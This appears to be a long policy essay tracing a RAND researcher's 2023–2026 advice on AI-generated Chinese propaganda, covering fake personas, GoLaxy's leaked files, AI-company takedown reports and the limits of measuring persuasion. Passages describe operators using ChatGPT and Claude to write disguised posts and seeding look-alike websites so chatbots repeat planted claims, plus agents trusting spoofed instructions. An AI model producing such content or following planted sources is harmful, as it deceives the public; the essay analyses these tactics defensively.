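Analyzing whole populations takes more computing power, which RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) describes as scarce even for the Pentagon's own influence work. Export controls may therefore slow the more ambitious forms of targeting, though they come too late to keep China from writing convincing posts. They may also be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to propaganda.

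### Preparing the military, and arming it

In a 2023 paper, Marcellino and his co-authors wanted the Pentagon to train the whole force to deal with widespread AI propaganda. Drawing on a government audit, they listed what the Pentagon lacked, including case studies, access to experts and simulated environments for practice. They also proposed red-teaming, in which a team tries out generative AI as an adversary might use it.

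One of their suggested lessons was to teach troops to look for anomalies in AI images, such as extra fingers. Image generators now make that mistake much less often, so the lesson is less useful. Red-teaming should stay useful for longer, because a team can repeat the exercise with each new model. RAND's 2025 summary still cites the same 2023 audit as evidence of the lack of training resources, which suggests slow progress.

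That summary describes a report by Marcellino (first author), Jonathan Welch and three other colleagues. They interviewed 18 experts and held a workshop with 24 participants from military influence organizations, according to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*. They concluded that the Pentagon should acquire generative AI for its own influence activities and coordinate those acquisitions better. They said it needs to be able to mount campaigns "where appropriate" as well as detect them.

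Marcellino and his co-authors discuss uses of AI that include cloning an enemy commander's voice to persuade troops to surrender, and testing messages on a chatbot that stands in for the target audience, according to The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025). They also warn that AI could magnify the damage from a bad decision, such as influencing the wrong audience, harming civilians or undermining American credibility. They recommend guidelines for using the models' output.

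The military's own ambitions are larger. US Special Operations Command wanted a system of AI agents with specialized roles "to increase the scale of influence operations," according to a document that Biddle (2025) describes in *Pentagon Document*. The command replied that humans would oversee such systems and that its operations do not target Americans. Those are real differences from what Marcellino fears China will do, but the system, like Li Bicheng's 2019 design, could fairly be described as a team of coordinated agents that shapes opinion abroad.

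### Declarations, talks and treaties

These plans complicate another of the 2023 options, a public declaration of the principles by which the United States would use generative AI for influence. The model was a State Department declaration on military AI from February 2023. Marcellino and colleagues hoped other countries might adopt similar principles, but they doubted a US declaration would reassure Beijing or Moscow.

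Marcellino's two positions are compatible, because the United States can declare principles for using the technology without promising to abstain from it. It could acquire the technology and still rule out fake grassroots campaigns, or require a named official to approve each operation. It would be harder to run synthetic personas while asking platforms to remove everyone else's. The 2023 paper notes that reports of covert American accounts probably reinforce Chinese suspicions, and that Chinese analysts who favor election interference present it as self-defense. A vague declaration would do little to change their minds.

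Marcellino and colleagues also suggested talks with China, perhaps beginning with Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between researchers and policy experts. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, writing alone, went further in RAND's *Biden Should Call China's Bluff on Responsible AI* (2023). China had just declared its opposition to using AI to manipulate public opinion. He called this a lie and proposed that President Biden ask Xi to sign a joint pledge along the same lines. He expected China to comply poorly, as it had with an Obama-era agreement on the theft of trade secrets, but thought a public promise would help hold Beijing accountable. That would require evidence of who had broken the pledge, so the cuts to American monitoring have also weakened the case for one.

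Limits on AI propaganda would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count, because the same model may write propaganda and answer customers' emails. Marcellino and colleagues acknowledged that attempts at cyber arms control had failed, but they still thought the idea worth studying, partly because China and Russia say they favor limits on "information weapons." They suggested starting with modest confidence-building measures.

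One such measure might be a channel for checking suspicious material during a crisis. According to an essay in China-US Focus, an unverified video can have its full effect within hours, and governments may lodge protests before anyone establishes the facts. Neither side would have to give up any capability to use the channel, but each would have to believe the other's answers.

In 2023, Marcellino and his co-authors wanted cooperation with allies to begin with sharing evidence of China's use of AI, especially with Taiwan, which Beijing has long used as a testing ground. They wanted agreement on norms and countermeasures to follow. They thought generative AI could extend China's reach to countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Philippines.

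Some of this work continues outside the US government. *AI in the Age of Fake (Imagined) Content* (Shin 2026), part of a project on the US–South Korean alliance, calls for international guardrails. Hybrid CoE, a European center that studies such threats, urges democracies in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) to combine new technical tools with conventional countermeasures. But the US government will have less information to share if it collects less.

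### What the public can learn

In a single sentence on public education, Marcellino and colleagues proposed making people aware of the threat and adding generative AI to existing media literacy programs. They gave no figures on how well such programs work. Munira Mustaffa, who runs a security consultancy, gave education more weight, though she was offering an expert opinion and not results from a tested program. She told Poynter (2023) that efforts against election disinformation should focus more on critical thinking and on people's tendency to favor what they already believe, and should not rely solely on technology.

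Deciding what to teach is difficult. Visual clues go out of date, and the wording of a text offers little evidence that AI wrote it. In a study cited by The Regulatory Review, AI-generated election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of cases. Media literacy courses also teach people to check claims against other sources, but a synthetic persona may never make a false claim. Trials of such courses often measure whether people get better at telling true headlines from false ones, so even a good result would be little evidence that the courses help against synthetic personas.

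A more relevant lesson would be that the replies under a post are not a reliable measure of public opinion. People who believed this would be less vulnerable to astroturfing even if they could not tell which accounts were fake. Researchers could test this by filling a discussion with fake accounts and checking whether readers who had been taught the lesson estimated public opinion more accurately than those who had not.

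General suspicion would be a poor substitute, because suspicious readers, like automated detectors, would mostly flag real people. If 1 percent of accounts are fake, and a course teaches people to spot half of them but also leads them to suspect 10 percent of real users, about 95 percent of the accounts they suspect will be real. Some influence operations aim to make Americans distrust one another, and such a course could help them.

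## How his advice changed after 2023, and how it has fared

Marcellino returned to the subject in October 2024, five weeks before the US presidential election, as a co-author of Smith and colleagues' long report on Li Bicheng. According to Yang (2024), in *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns*, the team drew on more than 220 Chinese journal articles and more than 20 English conference papers. In 2023 Li was still complaining that Chinese operations depended on human labor. State-sponsored researchers were building a simulated social network to test whether AI-written posts moved opinion in the intended direction.

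In 2023 the co-authors had no evidence that Beijing was using generative AI to write posts. By October 2024 they thought it was running open-source models and trying to get covert access to closed ones, according to The Washington Times (2024). They also thought existing language models were good enough to run Li's system. The newspaper also reports that the military itself has used ChatGPT through Spamouflage, a Chinese network of fake accounts, but that attribution is less certain. Eight months earlier, Beauchamp-Mustafaga had no direct evidence of military use, and the 2024 report, in a passage that Yang quotes, describes the military as probably one of many Chinese actors in this field.

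### The two lists compared

The 2024 recommendations below come from Yang, The Washington Times and a newsletter, RAND's *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation* (2024).

| Defense | 2023 paper | 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | Platforms should redouble their efforts against them | The same, in almost the same words |
| AI-made content | Invest in detection and watermarks, though neither was good enough yet | Invest in detection and require labels |
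| Public education | Add generative AI to media literacy programs | Promote media literacy and ways to recognize authentic content |
| Trust in government | Not on the list | Make government more trustworthy |
| Exposure | Set standards for attribution and watch for Chinese use of AI | Increase public reporting |
| Allies | Share evidence and agree on countermeasures, especially with Taiwan | Coordinate and share best practices, especially with Taiwan |

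The clearest change is the call for mandatory labels. In 2023 Marcellino and his co-authors proposed investing in watermarks, but doubted that Western rules for AI could restrain foreign propagandists. The same doubt applies to the labeling rules that China, the European Union and California have since adopted.

The list now includes trust in government, presumably because an official warning about a fake campaign only helps if people believe the official. Building trust is harder to turn into a program than the other recommendations, and covert American personas would undermine that trust as soon as somebody exposed them.

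None of the three summaries mentions identity checks, blockchain records, chip controls or arms control. Summaries leave things out, so the omission is weak evidence that Marcellino and his co-authors had changed their minds. RAND was still presenting identity checks as an option a month earlier, in the newsletter *Social Media Manipulation in the Era of AI* (2024).

In that September newsletter, RAND also judged that skeptical users "may still be the best defense," because the other defenses would take time and involve trade-offs. The 2023 paper had not ranked the options. The newsletter quotes Marcellino's colleague Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who said of AI manipulation that "we're going to have to learn to live with it." Marcellino may well agree, but neither statement is his.

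An episode from the previous month shows the risk of relying on skepticism. Jackson and Conroy (2024) recount in *Apocalypse later?* that Donald Trump accused Kamala Harris of using AI to fake a photo of a crowd at one of her rallies, though the crowd was real. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for people's ability to dismiss genuine evidence as fake once everyone knows that fakes are easy to make. Teaching the public to doubt what it sees makes such denials more believable, unless people also learn how to confirm what is true.

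### From the election to 2026

In *Generative AI's Potential Role in Information Warfare*, a video RAND released on US election day, November 5, 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Marcellino and Narayanan (2024) explain generative AI and how the Chinese military might use it to interfere in Taiwan's democracy. RAND's description still uses the language of 2023, saying that generative AI "could revolutionize" social media manipulation.

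In 2023 Marcellino and his co-authors expected a "revolutionary improvement" in astroturfing, but the Pentagon study he led in 2025 is more restrained. According to RAND's summary, AI does not necessarily give influence specialists new capabilities but multiplies the ones they have, such as writing messages, studying audiences and running campaigns. The two views are compatible, because AI may let a military team do the work it already does by hand on a far larger scale. But the later wording better fits what investigators have found.

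In February 2026 RAND asked Marcellino to predict the year's main event in AI, and he chose a massive cybersecurity incident. He worried that AI agents trust instructions that seem to come from a higher level of control, so an attacker who deceives one system could reach the others. He gave no new advice on propaganda, but the published questions were about jobs, RAND's own tools and how to use chatbots well, and RAND's introduction still listed Chinese fake accounts among his recent research topics. The interview therefore gives no reason to think he had changed his mind.

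Another of his claims, that language models learn the patterns in mathematics problems but cannot "do" math and will always fail as complexity rises, has held up poorly. He acknowledged in the same interview that a model could win gold in a mathematics competition, but models have since gone well beyond competitions. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. This matters for propaganda because in the 2023 paper, a synthetic persona was expected to give itself away over a long exchange, and defenders should not count on that weakness lasting.

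Three weeks after the interview, RAND published *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study of what the Chinese military writes about AI. Marcellino was the last of its four authors. They reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, concentrating on weapons and logistics. They left propaganda to RAND's earlier work and listed the military's future use of AI for influence operations as a question for later research.

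Wang and colleagues found no military articles on making AI "politically reliable." Beauchamp-Mustafaga had suggested in 2024 that the difficulty of keeping a model to the party line might hold the military back. Wang and colleagues think the military may assume that its models already comply. Much of the 2023 argument about China's intentions depends on how often ideas from Chinese military journals reach operations, a question they raise but leave open.

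### The forecast for 2024

Marcellino and colleagues wrote in 2023 that generative AI offered "the potential to target the whole country with tailored content by 2024." They contrasted this with Russia's 2016 effort, which had concentrated on swing states and particular groups of voters. Their claim was about what would become possible, so the 2024 election could not disprove it outright, but none of the operations exposed that year came close to covering the country.

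According to RAND's 2025 summary, Spamouflage used nearly 5,000 accounts posing as American voters to spread political messages copied from another social media site. Generative AI should have made such copying unnecessary. Russia's bot farm, however, did use AI to create fake American personas, and in August OpenAI disrupted an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. In September a US intelligence official told reporters that AI was "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool," according to The Washington Times.

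All this evidence comes from networks that somebody caught. A good synthetic persona escapes notice, so no count of exposed accounts can rule out a hidden network. But a lack of evidence is not a sign that the personas are hiding well. Anyone who believes in a much larger hidden effort needs another kind of evidence, such as documents from the people running it.

### What GoLaxy built

The leaked files from GoLaxy, the Chinese company that had compiled material on 117 members of Congress, are evidence of that kind. *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) discusses the company's "Smart Propaganda System," which collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates resilient personas. It also connects GoLaxy to Chinese intelligence agencies and to operations around Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024.

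This goes well beyond the 2023 journal articles, which only proposed systems, because a company had built one. It supports Marcellino's claims about Chinese interest and the move toward personas, but it is weaker evidence of what generative AI has added. The Hong Kong operation came more than two years before ChatGPT, and Rozenshtein and colleagues describe the effectiveness of such campaigns as fundamentally hard to measure.

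GoLaxy's targets also differ from those in the 2023 scenario, where huge numbers of fake friends talk to ordinary people. A file on members of Congress suggests an interest in specific individuals. OECD's *China Uses AI-Generated Personas to Interfere in Taiwan Elections* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also suggests this. It says that GoLaxy (Zhongke Tianji in Chinese) has developed personas aimed at influential people, to interfere in Taiwan's 2026 and 2028 elections. The entry is an AI-written digest of press reports, so its claim still needs confirmation. But it fits what Beauchamp-Mustafaga found in Chinese military journals, where some authors wanted "precision cognitive attacks," meaning messages tailored to small groups or single people.

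If this is the main use, some of the 2023 defenses become much less useful. Raising the price of an account makes a million personas expensive but hardly affects an operator who needs 200 good ones. Defenders would have to warn the likely targets and help them check who is contacting them.

Marcellino and his co-authors' most consistent advice was to do more against fake accounts, but platforms have meanwhile done less. According to Rozenshtein and colleagues, platforms have cut back the teams that did this work, and cooperation between companies, researchers and government has broken down. These changes have made detection harder, regardless of any improvement in the fakes.

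### Exposure by AI companies

The 2023 paper put little weight on safeguards in Western models, since propagandists can use other models. Many have chosen American products anyway. DiResta reports that the Iranian propagandists who drafted doctrine with Claude also used it to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to mass-produce articles.

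A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed shows what a company can learn from such customers. According to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the operators logged in to ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. They asked for social media posts, mostly in English, and told the model to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. The posts criticized Ukraine and the European Union and promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed research center based in Israel. Its website listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute.

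A social media platform would have seen only the finished posts, without the clues the operators had asked ChatGPT to remove, but OpenAI could see the request itself. OpenAI shared information with Meta, which then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic websites. The 2023 paper predicted that AI would make attribution harder, but in this case the operators' use of ChatGPT created a new record of who was writing and what they wanted.

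Brandt, who used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wants AI companies to publish regular reports on such activity, as social media companies have learned to do. Other platforms could act on the findings, and researchers could follow the leads. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing With AI*, a Tech Policy Press article, criticizes existing reports because most identify an actor and describe what the company blocked without examining how the accounts worked together. Such cooperation is often the best evidence of an organized effort, and it remains visible when every post is different.

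This defense also has a large blind spot, because an operator who downloads a model and runs it on private servers leaves no record with its maker. GoLaxy, for example, built its personas on a downloadable model. Companies therefore mostly catch operators who want the best commercial product or are careless. Their reports are a poor guide to how common AI propaganda is, but they have still exposed some operations, which is much better than the 2023 paper led readers to expect from AI companies.

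### Chatbots as messengers

A second gap in the 2023 list has opened because people now ask chatbots questions that they used to type into a search engine. Chatbots have repeated falsehoods that propagandists planted online, and removing fake accounts does not stop this. The propagandists publish the same claim on several websites that look independent. When a user asks about the subject, the chatbot finds some of those pages online and summarizes them in its usual neutral tone. The method works best on obscure subjects, where few accurate pages compete with the planted ones.

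Marcellino and his 2023 co-authors described a similar problem in their discussion of Taiwan. In "keyword squatting," an operator publishes masses of material to influence the search results for a particular term. They expected AI to automate the writing without changing how the tactic works. Now the reader may never see the list of results, and so has less chance to notice that the sources are unfamiliar.

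The tactic fits their argument about the messenger well, because people may already trust a chatbot, while a synthetic persona has to earn their trust over weeks of conversation. The Burke Institute's operators built much of what the tactic would need, including a website, research papers and an index that ranks countries by sovereignty and praises Russia. Brandt does not report that any chatbot cited this material.

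Defenses against this have to work inside the chatbot or its search tool. A company can exclude known propaganda sites, give more weight to established sources and show users where each claim came from. The 2023 proposal for a public record of journalists' reputations might be more useful here than for human readers because software could check the record before every answer, but someone would still have to decide which journalists deserve a good reputation.

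### Whether the campaigns change opinion

Most exposed campaigns have had little measurable effect. In their TIME article *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023), as posted by RAND, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino discussed a Chinese network that Meta had removed. More than half a million Facebook users followed at least one of its accounts, but click farms in Vietnam and Brazil had boosted its reach, so the figure is a poor measure of genuine readers. They concluded that people still ran the network and that it had "marginal real-world results."

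The later record is similar. RAND still described China's results as limited in October 2024. Most of the Burke Institute posts got few views, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of level three on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. At level three, an operation is active on several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real communities.

One exception is a pro-China campaign on YouTube, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute linked to AI-generated content. Yang reports that it had about 120 million views by December 2023. The institute considered it one of the most successful China-related operations ever seen on social media. However, some of the views may have come from bots or from people who clicked away after a few seconds, and view counts do not show whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

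People who take the threat seriously can reply that the usual studies would miss an effect that matters. Suppose a campaign persuades one voter in a thousand to switch from one candidate to the other. The gap between the candidates changes by 0.2 percentage points, enough to decide a very close election. To detect a change of size d in a proportion p, a researcher who compares two equal groups needs roughly

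n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

people in each group. This assumes a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.001, n is 4 million. A study with 2,000 people in each group can reliably detect only a change of about 4.5 percentage points. A finding of no effect from a study of that size is good evidence against mass persuasion, but not against a shift of one voter in a thousand.

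The same arithmetic is a problem for the other side, because nobody can show that an effect exists if it is too small to detect, and an effect that small would change the result of very few elections. RAND's research on China cannot settle the matter either. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the congressional commission that he mainly studies the inputs to Chinese operations, such as strategy and technology, which do not show what the operations achieve.

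Campaigns that aim to change what people talk about, the subject of the Clemson researchers' interview with Jackson and Hendrix, would require other studies. Researchers could compare how much people discussed a planted story before and after it appeared, and check whether any increase continued among accounts unconnected to the operation. For astroturfing, they could ask people before and after a campaign what share of the country holds the view it promotes.
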